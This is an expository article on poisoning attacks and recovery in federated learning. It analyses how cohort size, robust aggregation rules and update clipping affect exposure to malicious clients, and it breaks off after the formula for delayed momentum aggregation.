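# Recovery from Poisoning in Federated Learning and the Role of Client Sampling

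## Federated averaging, poisoning and what recovery means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. A central server keeps the shared model. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the usual algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in which the server averages those changes. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it in its voice assistant Siri.

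Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can poison the model by sending back any numbers they choose, because plain FedAvg will average them in. Most research on poisoning is about keeping bad updates out, and much less is about what to do once they are in. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) called efficient recovery "largely unexplored". *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorted the field's defences by stage and listed only FedRecover as acting after training. The number of clients that the server samples each round may affect both how much poison gets in and how fast its effects fade.

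### One round

Training runs for T rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects n of the N clients. These n are the cohort.
2. Each selected client downloads the current model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (many small parameter adjustments, each of which reduces the error on a few examples).
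4. The server collects the changes and averages them.
5. The server adds the average to the shared model.

As Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, write it, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} p_i \Delta_i}{\sum_{i \in S_t} p_i}$$

where w_t is the model at the start of round t, S_t is the cohort, Δ_i is the change that client i sends, and p_i is its weight, normally the number of training examples it holds.

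Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and a cohort of three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples trains it. Local training changes the parameter by +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, respectively. The average weighted by example count is (100 × 0.5 − 300 × 0.1 + 600 × 0.2) / 1000 = 0.14, so the new parameter is 2.14. With equal weights, the change would be 0.2.

The server usually has to rely on a client's own report of how much data it holds, so a malicious client can gain weight by overstating the amount. If the client with 100 examples reported 9,100, the step would grow from 0.14 to 0.46. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight.

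### Why servers sample, and from whom

Federated learning has two common settings. In cross-device training, the clients are phones and similar devices, and the server has to sample them because most are unavailable. A phone may check in only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. Wang and colleagues report that typically under 1% of devices are available at any moment. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations with their own data centres, and usually all of them join every round.

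| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients (N) | thousands to billions | up to about 100 |
| Cohort (n) | typically 50 to 5,000 | usually all, so n = N |
| Availability | a small, changing fraction | almost always |
| Identity | no client identifiers; a device may take part only once | the server can address each client |

Efficiency is another reason to sample. McMahan and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, among 100 clients and counted the rounds a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy. In their harder data split, it took 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten, and 380 with all hundred. Going from one client to ten cut the rounds by a factor of about five, while going from ten to a hundred cut them by less than half. They chose ten for most of their later experiments. In separate tests on photographs, accuracy varied noticeably from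 round to round with a single client, and became steadier when they averaged over more.

That harder split was an extreme case of non-IID data, meaning client datasets that differ systematically from one another. McMahan and colleagues sorted the images by digit and distributed them so that most clients held only two digits. The ten-client run needed 664 rounds on this split, compared with 87 on shuffled data. Real client data is normally non-IID because people write, type and photograph differently. This complicates defence because honest updates also differ from one another, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from someone with unusual handwriting.

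Let f be the number of clients the attacker controls, and q = f/N their share of all clients. When every client joins every round, each cohort has exactly the malicious share q. When the server samples clients, the share varies randomly between cohorts, and a cohort can have a malicious majority even when q is well below half. How often this happens depends on the cohort size n. A server that cannot recognise a client from one round to the next will also struggle to exclude it or undo its past contributions.

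Many experiments fit neither setting well. BackFed's standard configuration for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 100 clients and samples 10 per round. It combines a number of clients typical of silos with the kind of sampling used for phones.

### What poisoning does to a model

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that contain a trigger, a feature the attacker chooses. The trigger can be artificial, such as a white rectangle in the corner of an image, or natural. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a natural trigger, in which the model labels some green cars as birds and classifies other cars correctly.

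The attacker may alter only the training data on the clients it controls (data poisoning), or it may write their updates directly (model poisoning), which gives it more freedom.

A tester can detect an untargeted attack by measuring accuracy on ordinary test data. To measure a backdoor, the tester has to add the trigger to test inputs and calculate how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, which is called the attack success rate. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) reports both numbers for every attack, as main task accuracy and backdoor accuracy. An operator can compute main task accuracy at any time, but has to know the trigger to compute backdoor accuracy, and in a real attack the operator often doesn't know it.

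Khan and colleagues rank backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks because backdoors spoil only a subset of inputs. That ranking is fair as a measure of breadth, but the order is arguably reversed for someone trying to restore a model. Sun and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is easier to detect because it lowers overall performance.

### One bad update among five

Suppose five clients send changes to one parameter: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.0. Malicious clients then replace the lowest values one at a time, each sending 50. The table compares the plain average with three alternatives. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Clipping reduces any update larger than a limit, here 2, to that limit before averaging.

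| Malicious clients | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Average after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 5 | 10.84 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 2 of 5 | 20.66 | 1.2 | 17.43 | 1.46 |
| 3 of 5 | 30.46 | 50.0 | 33.73 | 1.66 |

One bad value can ruin the average. The trimmed mean works until one end has more bad values than it trims there, and the median works until the malicious clients are a majority. Clipping never fails abruptly, but every malicious client shifts the result a little.

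Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates linearly, including averaging, can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values. If a client's update has weight a in the sum, and the client knows or can guess what the others will contribute, it can subtract their contribution from whatever total it wants, divide by a, and send the result.

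Rules that limit the effect of outlying updates are called robust aggregation. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean for models with many parameters, where the server applies the rule to each parameter separately. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole update and discards the rest. In the version that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses, the server assumes that b of the n updates in the cohort are malicious, with b less than half of n. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − b nearest updates, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. With one malicious client in the example above, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the smallest total, so Krum would return one of them.

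### Enlarged updates and clipping

With equal weights, each client contributes 1/n of the step, so a larger cohort dilutes an attacker's update if that update is of ordinary size. But an attacker who wants to install a particular model w* can send n(w* − w_t) instead. The server divides this by n, so the new model is w* plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Sun and colleagues note that the honest changes are small once training has nearly converged, so the result is close to w*. Raising the cohort from 10 to 100 clients doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can multiply by 100 instead of 10.

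Clipping counters this. The server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if the length exceeds a limit M, scales the update down to length M. One client can then move the model by at most M/n, so averaging again dilutes its effect.

Sun and colleagues tested a limit on the length of client updates using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, including one attacker trying to plant a backdoor that would make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

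The newer results of Dao and colleagues are less encouraging. They found that clipping stopped an attack that relied on enlarged updates but was much less effective against an attacker who sent normal-sized updates over many rounds. On CIFAR-10, when malicious clients sent enlarged updates in a single round, the attack success rate was 99.4% under FedAvg and 0.0% with clipping. They then let the attacker control 10% of clients for 300 rounds and send normal-sized updates whenever the server sampled one of those clients. Against a fixed trigger pattern, clipping lowered the success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

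These rules also assume that the server can inspect or constrain individual updates. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, so even checking the length of a single update requires an additional mechanism.

### Resisting, detecting and recovering

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as either staying unaffected by threats or recovering from them automatically. An operator needs to distinguish resistance, which is how little the model's performance drops during an attack, from recovery, which is its return to normal afterwards, because a method can do well at one and badly at the other.

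In the 300-round CIFAR-10 attack with the fixed trigger, the trimmed mean was less resistant than plain FedAvg but recovered faster. Over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the attack success rate was 82.6% with the trimmed mean and 58.2% with FedAvg. After the attack stopped, the rate stayed above 50% for 20 rounds with the trimmed mean and 263 rounds with FedAvg.

Detection is the separate task of working out which clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues observe that detectors need enough updates to classify clients with confidence, and by then the model is often already poisoned. Excluding the malicious clients prevents further harm, but the effects of their past updates remain in the model's parameters.

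Recovery itself can take three routes, and each demands different knowledge:

- Passive recovery means carrying on with honest training and letting the damage fade. It requires only that the attack has ended. Lachnit and Karame attribute the fading of backdoors to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what further training does not reinforce.
- Rollback means restoring a saved copy of the model from before the attack. The operator must know when the attack began, and Cao and colleagues warn that the server usually does not.
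- Rebuilding means producing a new model without the attackers' contributions, either by training again from scratch with the remaining clients or by reconstructing the training from stored updates. The operator must know who the attackers were. Training from scratch also asks every remaining client to do all its work a second time, which may be too much for phones.

Whichever route the operator takes, ordinary accuracy is a poor sign of recovery because it can return while a backdoor remains. Honest clients train on ordinary inputs, so each round of honest training directly repairs accuracy on those inputs. If none of their data contains the trigger, this training can correct the backdoor only as a side effect. In the FedAvg run above, the fixed trigger still worked more than half the time about 260 rounds after the last malicious update.

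A recovery criterion needs to compare the attack success rate with that of a clean model, which is not always near zero. Some attacks tune the trigger to exploit features that the model has already learned. Dao and colleagues tested one such attack, IBA, on CIFAR-10 and measured success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning. At that rate, a clean model would fail a 50% threshold for recovery.

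## How cohort size changes exposure to malicious clients

The amount of damage to recover from depends partly on which clients the server randomly draws. Basic probability gives the chance of drawing an unusually high share of malicious clients at each cohort size n.

### Counting malicious clients in a cohort

Suppose the server draws n different clients at random from N, of which the attacker controls f. Every possible cohort is equally likely. To form a cohort with exactly k malicious clients, take k of the f malicious ones and n − k of the N − f honest ones. Dividing the number of ways to do this by the number of possible cohorts gives the hypergeometric distribution of X, the number of malicious clients in the cohort:

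$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{f}{k}\binom{N-f}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) works through a case with 100 clients, five of them malicious, and a cohort of 20. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is about 68%.

If N is much larger than n, drawing one client barely changes the mix among those left. Each place in the cohort then goes to a malicious client with probability q, almost independently of the other places, and X approximately follows the binomial distribution:

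$$P(X = k) \approx \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

For the case above, the binomial gives 64% instead of 68%.

Under either formula the expected value of X is nq, so the expected malicious share X/n is q at every cohort size. The variance of the share does depend on n:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X}{n}\right) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The second factor is close to 1 when the cohort is a small part of the population, which leaves about q(1 − q)/n. It is 0 when every client joins. A larger cohort therefore keeps the malicious share in each round closer to its average, without changing that average.

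In small populations the binomial can be badly wrong, because X can never exceed f. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses 40 clients, four of them malicious, and samples ten per round. The malicious share therefore can't exceed 40%, yet the binomial gives a probability of 0.0016 that at least half the cohort is malicious. With 100 clients and ten attackers, half of a 20-client cohort is malicious only if the server draws all ten attackers. The exact probability is about 1 in 94 million, and the binomial overstates it by a factor of roughly 670. Many experiments use about 100 clients, so they may contain far fewer rounds in which at least half the cohort is malicious than a large deployment with the same q and n.

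### From five clients to twenty

Take q = 0.1 and a population large enough for the binomial. With five clients, the chance of at least one malicious client is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. A malicious majority needs three or more:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.0086$$

That is about one round in 117, but training lasts many rounds. If the server draws a fresh sample each round, the chance of at least one malicious majority in T rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵀ, where P is the probability for a single round. For 500 rounds, this is about 0.99.

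| Cohort size n | Standard deviation of malicious share | At least one malicious client | Half or more malicious | At least one such majority in 500 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.0086 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.65 | 0.0016 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.88 | 0.000007 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.96 | 0.00000004 | 0.00002 |

Increasing the cohort from five clients to twenty doubles the chance that a round contains an attacker but makes a malicious majority about 1,200 times less likely.

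Adding a client to the cohort can sometimes raise the risk. A cohort of six has a malicious majority with probability 0.016, nearly twice the figure for five, because three malicious clients are enough in both cases and the larger cohort gives attackers one more place to fill.

The figures also depend heavily on how many malicious clients the aggregation rule can tolerate. For instance, the usual analysis of Krum requires n to be at least 2X + 3, so a cohort of five tolerates only one malicious client. The chance of sampling more than one is 0.081 per round, about ten times the chance of sampling a malicious majority.

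*FedVal* (2023) overestimates this risk. For a defence that tolerates up to 40% malicious clients, with q = 0.1 and n = 30, it concludes that an attack will very likely break through within 25,000 rounds. But its sum starts at nine malicious clients, which is only 30% of the cohort. Nine or more occur about once in 500 rounds. Exceeding 40% takes at least thirteen, and the chance of that happening even once in 25,000 rounds is about 6%.

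### Concentrated and diluted attacks under plain averaging

Whether a larger cohort helps depends on how the server combines the updates. Under plain averaging, if all updates have equal weight and ordinary size, the attacker's influence in a round is proportional to the malicious share X/n, with no threshold at half. Over 500 rounds at q = 0.1, that share has an expected total of 50 at every cohort size. The standard deviation is 3.0 for cohorts of five and 1.5 for cohorts of twenty, so the total amount of poison is practically the same for both.

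Cohort size changes the timing of exposure to malicious clients. With five clients, 59% of rounds are free of attackers, and the rest have an average malicious share of 24%. With twenty, only 12% of rounds are free of attackers, but the average share in the others is 11%. Attacks are therefore rarer but more concentrated in small cohorts than in large ones. Which cohort size does more harm depends on whether damage grows faster than the malicious share and on how much of the damage fades between attacks, which the section on continued honest training discusses.

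In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with 50 clients, five per round, under plain averaging. Malicious clients relabelled every image of one class as another. Recall, the share of that class's test images that the model still labelled correctly, varied with the number of attackers in each round. It could drop by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more attackers than the one before, and it could rise by similar amounts when the number fell.

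Even the final model's recall depended on which clients were sampled in the last round. It was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, when that cohort included at least one attacker than when it included none. Tolpegin and colleagues kept the cohort at five clients throughout, so their results show the effect of the number of attackers in the cohort (X) but not of cohort size (n).

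Unless the server clips updates, one malicious client can cancel the dilution by multiplying its update by n. One attacker per round is then enough, so exposure depends on the probability of sampling at least one, which rises from 0.41 with five clients to 0.88 with twenty. Unprotected averaging is therefore more exposed to this attack with the larger cohort. Clipping restores the dilution, so the concentrated attacks in small cohorts again roughly balance the more frequent but diluted attacks in large ones.

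A large cohort also cannot help if the average malicious share is already harmful. *XFED* (2026), which presents an attack by uncoordinated malicious clients, simulated 10,000 clients and sampled 1% of them per round. Plain FedAvg remained highly vulnerable, and the attack became more effective as the malicious fraction rose. Even at q = 0.2, the probability of a malicious majority among 100 sampled clients is below one in a billion, so unlucky draws are a poor explanation for the damage.

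A larger cohort also lets each attacker take part in more rounds, since a given client is selected in Tn/N rounds on average. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a server sampling a few thousand devices per round from hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same device twice. An attacker with one device therefore has very few chances to attack. In cross-silo training, a single compromised organisation may be able to attack every round.

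Many backdoor experiments simplify how malicious clients are sampled. Lachnit and Karame distinguish a fixed-pool model, in which the attacker controls a set fraction of clients and sampling determines when they appear, from a fixed-frequency model, in which one malicious client appears at regular intervals. Sun and colleagues compared random sampling with one attacker every 1/(qn) rounds and found similar results, though the attack was slightly more effective on the regular schedule. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) gives two conditions under which a regular schedule can reasonably replace random sampling: at most one attacker per round, and a population much larger than the number of attackers.

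Those conditions fail at q = 0.1 and n = 20, where the average round has two attackers. A fixed-frequency experiment can also confound a comparison of cohort sizes, because raising n without changing the schedule weakens the attacker. One attacker every ten rounds corresponds to q = 1% when n = 10 but only 0.1% when n = 100.

### Minimum cohorts for robust aggregation

Robust aggregation tolerates malicious clients only up to a threshold, so rounds with a high proportion of them matter far more. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that if a defence designed for full participation is applied unchanged to sampled clients, a single round with a malicious majority can destroy the training run.

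*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) examines how large the cohort must be to avoid this. A "Byzantine" client is one that may send anything. The paper analyses FedAvg with the average replaced by a rule that tolerates up to b malicious updates, where b < n/2. Its guarantee requires X ≤ b in all T rounds.

The derivation starts from a standard bound on the tail of the hypergeometric distribution. For any share α above q,

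$$P(X \ge \alpha n) \le e^{-n D(\alpha, q)}, \qquad D(\alpha, q) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

D measures how far α lies from q. The chance of a bad round somewhere in T rounds is at most T times the chance in one round. Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure, so that 99% confidence means δ = 0.01. Requiring T times the bound to be at most δ gives n ≥ ln(T/δ)/D(α, q). Setting α to one half, with a small allowance because b must be a whole number below n/2, gives the smallest cohort for which they guarantee convergence:

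$$n_{\text{conv}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\delta)}{D(1/2,\, q)} \right\rceil + 2$$

For q = 0.1, D(1/2, q) is 0.511. With T = 500 and δ = 0.01, ln(4T/δ) = ln(200,000) = 12.21. Dividing 12.21 by 0.511 gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26.

The formula does not include the population size N, although the cohort can't exceed N. The number of rounds matters only through its logarithm, so going from 500 to 50,000 rounds would raise the required cohort size from 26 to 35. The malicious fraction q matters much more, because D shrinks towards zero as q approaches one half.

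"Convergence" here allows for a residual error that more training does not remove. For a rule such as the trimmed mean, this error is proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

where σ² is the noise in each client's gradients, K is the number of local training steps, and ζ² measures how much the honest clients' data differ. A larger cohort lets the server choose a smaller b/n, because X strays less from nq. But no choice of cohort can bring the error below the order of q. Allouah and colleagues give a second cohort size, beyond which the order of the error stops improving:

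$$n_{\text{flat}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-q)^2},\, \frac{3}{q}\right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\delta} \right\rceil + 2$$

For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the two formulas give:

| Malicious fraction q | Smallest cohort for convergence | Cohort beyond which gains flatten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 17 | 735 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 369 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 186 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 308 |
| 0.4 | 601 | 1,223 |

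If either value exceeds N, the server samples all clients. With 1,000 clients and q = 0.2, the server reaches the second threshold by sampling just under a fifth of them. Only the order of the error flattens, so a larger cohort may still reduce the error modestly.

A cohort of 26 is sufficient but probably not necessary. A direct binomial calculation shows that a cohort of 19 already keeps the chance of a malicious majority in 500 rounds below 1%. Allouah and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cohort size needed to meet the target, but for the same q, T and δ it rules out only cohorts of one or two. The required size grows with T in the same way under both results, but the values they give are far apart.

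Meeting the first threshold also has a price, because a small cohort needs a wide safety margin. At n = 26 and q = 0.1 the average number of attackers is 2.6, yet Allouah and colleagues set b to 11. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what such caution costs. If a cohort contains m malicious clients and the rule tolerates b, the worst-case squared error of the aggregate, relative to the spread of the honest updates, is at least

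$$\frac{b}{n - m - b}$$

With n = 26, m = 3 and b = 11, the bound is 0.92. If the server knew that there were exactly three attackers and set b = 3, the bound would be 0.15. A cohort of 100 can meet the same 99% requirement with b = 27, and with ten attackers the bound is 0.43. Setting b too low is worse than setting it too high, because the error can then be arbitrarily large, as Chen and colleagues show with the trimmed mean.

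These thresholds do not apply to plain averaging, which tolerates no arbitrary updates. Its b would be 0, and the chance of sampling at least one malicious client rises with n.

### Experiments with robust aggregation

Allouah and colleagues tested cohort size on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They used 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and trained for 500 rounds with cohorts of 1 to 56 clients, in steps of 5. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then took the trimmed mean. Training failed with cohorts smaller than 30.

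This failure is partly a result of the experiment's design. In rounds with no more than b malicious clients, those clients reversed the sign of their updates. If a round had more than b, the experimenters assumed that the attackers had taken control and set every parameter of the model to zero. A network of this type cannot usefully learn again from all zeros, so one such round ends the run. The experiment therefore mainly shows whether any round sampled more than b malicious clients, and gives little information about how much damage a real attack would do in that round.

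The location of the threshold also depends partly on chance. With b just under half, as in this experiment, the exact hypergeometric probability of at least one fatal round in 500 is about 61% for a cohort of 21, 6% for 26 and 2% for 31. The theoretical requirement for q = 0.2 is a cohort of 57, larger than any tested, so the successful runs also show that the formula is conservative.

In a second set of runs, 15 of the 150 clients were malicious. Allouah and colleagues used the cohort sizes prescribed by their formula, which were 26 clients for 500 rounds on FEMNIST (b = 11) and 29 clients for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10 (b = 13). They tested four attacks and present the results as support for the theory. But they used only one cohort size per dataset, so these runs do not compare sizes. They also could not show the gains flattening, because the second threshold for q = 0.1 is larger than the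 whole population of 150. A further experiment varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35, and more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, let the attackers act in rounds where most participating clients were malicious, instead of setting the model to zero. Five of their 25 clients were malicious, and each client joined a round independently with a fixed probability. Robust versions of FedAvg collapsed in the first pass through the data on CIFAR-10, where that probability was 10%, and in the third or fourth pass on MNIST, where it was 50%.

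The sampling probabilities are consistent with the difference between the two cases. At 10% participation, the average cohort has 2.5 clients, and at least half of the participants are malicious in about 19% of rounds, compared with about 0.2% at 50% participation. But the two cases also used different datasets. Otsuka and colleagues object that the method of Allouah and colleagues requires cohorts too large for efficient communication and offers no protection if a malicious majority still occurs. The next section covers remedies for small cohorts, such as reusing stored updates from absent clients.

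### When participation varies

So far the server has chosen n. When clients drop in and out, as phones and satellites do, the number taking part also varies. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, study the resulting risk, which they call Dynamic Participation Exposure. It occurs when a round's participants violate, or nearly violate, the conditions that the aggregation rule needs, even though the full population satisfies them.

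One simulation used 200 clients, 15% of them malicious (q = 0.15), and a rule that tolerates a malicious share below 0.33. Each client joined a round independently with equal probability. At a probability of 2%, or an average of four clients per round, more than 21% of non-empty rounds reached the 0.33 threshold.

However, exposure does not always rise steadily as participation falls. In this example, a lone participant is malicious with probability 15%. With two or three participants, one attacker is enough to reach the threshold, and the probability is 28% or 39%. With four participants, it takes two attackers, and the probability drops to 11%. As participation approaches zero, nearly every non-empty round has just one client, and exposure falls back towards 15%. This is still unsafe because the lone client determines the whole update.

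The formula for accumulating risk over rounds assumes that rounds are independent, but satellite orbits, weather and schedules can repeatedly bring the same clients together. Bad rounds may then come in clusters.

Maric and Abbas stress that violating the condition does not necessarily make the model fail. The outcome also depends on the aggregation rule, what the attackers send, how much the honest updates vary and the current state of the model. In another simulation, they used the median to estimate a set of parameters over 300 rounds while the attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The squared error fell below 0.001 with 30% participation but levelled off near 0.01 with 3%, where rounds regularly broke the condition. The estimate was worse at 3%, but it did not collapse as the models of Otsuka and colleagues did. Attacks may do less damage in a simple simulated estimation problem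 than in a neural network, so neither result establishes what a single round that breaks the condition would do to a deployed model.

All the probabilities above assume that malicious clients are no more likely to take part than honest ones. An attacker can often change that by keeping its devices charged and online. If malicious clients are available with probability a_M and honest ones with probability a_H, the expected malicious share among participants is approximately

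$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{f a_M}{f a_M + (N-f) a_H}$$

If attackers control 10% of devices (q = 0.1) and are always available, while honest clients are available 10% of the time, attackers make up 53% of the available devices. If only 1% of honest devices are available, which is in line with the figures for phones, attackers need to control 1% of all devices to make up half of those available. Once the attackers' average share passes one half, a larger cohort makes a malicious majority more likely.

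Attackers can also time their participation. Maric and Abbas describe adversaries that stay away when many honest clients are present and act together when few are. Tolpegin and colleagues note that Gboard's requirement for phones to be charging and on wi-fi creates this opportunity, because fewer honest phones are available during the day, when many are in use.

One experiment varied the attacker's availability, meaning the chance that each place in the five-client cohort went to a malicious client, from 0.6 to 0.9, starting at round 75. When the attacker controlled at least 10% of the 50 clients, higher availability did more damage, and recall for the attacked class fell by more than 20%. When it controlled only one or two clients, availability made little difference, because two clients can fill at most two of the five places. However the attacker times its participation, malicious clients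 cannot form a majority in a round with more than twice as many participants as there are malicious clients.

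## Limiting damage when cohorts must stay small

If bandwidth or client availability keeps the cohort below the sizes in the previous section, malicious clients will probably be the majority in some rounds. A more sophisticated aggregation rule does not solve this problem if it uses only the current round's updates.

Suppose five clients send 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 for one parameter. The attackers could be the two that sent 1 or the three that sent 5, and any rule gives the same result either way. A rule that tolerates two attackers out of five has to return something close to 5, which is what the attackers want when there are three of them. With a cohort of one, as Allouah and colleagues point out, training is safe only if the server never draws a malicious client. If a fraction q of clients is malicious, the probability of this over T rounds is (1 − q)ᵀ, or 61% for q = 0.001 and 500 rounds.

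This argument need not hold if the server has other information. Some defences compare each update with one that the server computes on its own trusted data, but Chen and colleagues note that data similar enough to the clients' may raise privacy concerns. Without trusted data, the server can still limit how far one round moves the model, reuse what clients sent in earlier rounds, or wait for more clients.

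### Clipping gradient differences

The fixed clipping limit M described earlier lets attackers push the model just as far late in training as at the start. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, proposed a limit that shrinks as the model settles. Their method works with gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error changes as each parameter changes. The server keeps a running estimate g_t of the honest clients' average gradient, and each round has four steps:

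1. The server moves the model against the estimate: w_{t+1} = w_t − γg_t, where γ is the step size.
2. Each sampled client computes its gradient at the new model and at the old one, on the same examples, and sends the difference d_i.
3. The server clips every difference to the length λ = κ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖, where κ is a constant.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the clipped differences and adds the result to the estimate:

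$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\mathrm{clip}_\lambda(d_i)\}_{i \in S_t}\big)$$

The limit assumes smoothness, meaning that gradients change by at most L times the distance the model moves. An honest client's gradient difference is therefore never longer than L‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖, so a large enough κ leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose the estimate for one parameter is 1.0 and the clipping limit is 0.2. Two honest clients send −0.1 and +0.1, and three attackers send −50. Clipping turns each −50 into −0.2, so the median is −0.2 and the new estimate is 0.8. Without clipping, the new estimate would be −49.

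The attackers have still shifted the estimate, and the error would persist because later rounds only add to that estimate. The server therefore runs a refresh round with a small probability r. It samples a larger cohort, asks each client for a gradient computed on all of its data, and replaces the estimate with a robust aggregate of those gradients.

The guarantee assumes smoothness, a malicious fraction below one half with a known upper bound, and a limit ζ² on how much honest clients' gradients differ. If ŵ is a model picked at random from the run, then

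$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \le \frac{2\Phi}{\gamma T} + \frac{4A\zeta^2}{r}$$

where F is the honest clients' average loss, Φ depends on the starting point, and A grows with the assumed malicious fraction. The first term vanishes with more training, while the second is a floor that remains unless honest clients have the same data. The bound holds even when the server samples one client per ordinary round.

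Refresh rounds are the method's main drawback. The proof requires a guaranteed honest majority in these rounds, so the refresh cohort must be at least f divided by the malicious share that the rule tolerates. With q = 0.1 and a rule that tolerates 40%, the cohort must include at least a quarter of all clients, which is hardly realistic for phones. Refreshing less often raises the floor. To keep the computation for refreshes in line with that of ordinary rounds, r can be at most the batch size divided by the number of examples per client. With batches of 32 and 1,000 examples per client, r is at most 0.032, which multiplies the floor by about 31. Allouah and colleagues criticise the method for this reason.

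Malinovsky and colleagues tested clipping on a simple classifier with 15 honest and five malicious clients, sampling four per round. The attackers behaved honestly except when they made up at least three of the four sampled clients, when they sent updates that pushed the model back to its starting point. This happens in only about one round in 31, yet without clipping the model stayed at that point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution for every value of κ tested, though more slowly for some. This was an easy case, because every client had the whole dataset.

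For neural networks, the paper uses a variant without refresh rounds because the original technique works poorly there. Clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, and the server clips the difference between each client's momentum and the previous aggregate. This variant has no convergence proof. On non-IID handwritten digits, again with five malicious clients out of 20, both robust rules tested failed against the push-back attack without clipping. Under three other attacks, the rules did as well or better with clipping than without it.

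### Delayed momentum aggregation

With clipping, attackers can still sometimes control the aggregate. DeMoA, an algorithm by Otsuka and colleagues, prevents them from getting a majority in it by storing the latest momentum from every client and aggregating all N vectors in every round, including those of absent clients. Suppose five of 25 clients are malicious, and a round samples three clients, two of them malicious. Attackers then supply 67% of the vectors in a rule that uses only new updates, but 20% in DeMoA.

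Each client takes part independently with probability p, so the average cohort is pN. Let β be the weight of a new gradient and h_i^t the gradient that client i computes in round t. The stored vector becomes

$$m_i^t = \begin{cases} (1-\beta p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \beta h_i^t & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part} \\ (1-\beta p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and the server then updates the model:

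$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \gamma\,\mathrm{Agg}(m_1^t, \dots, m_N^t)$$

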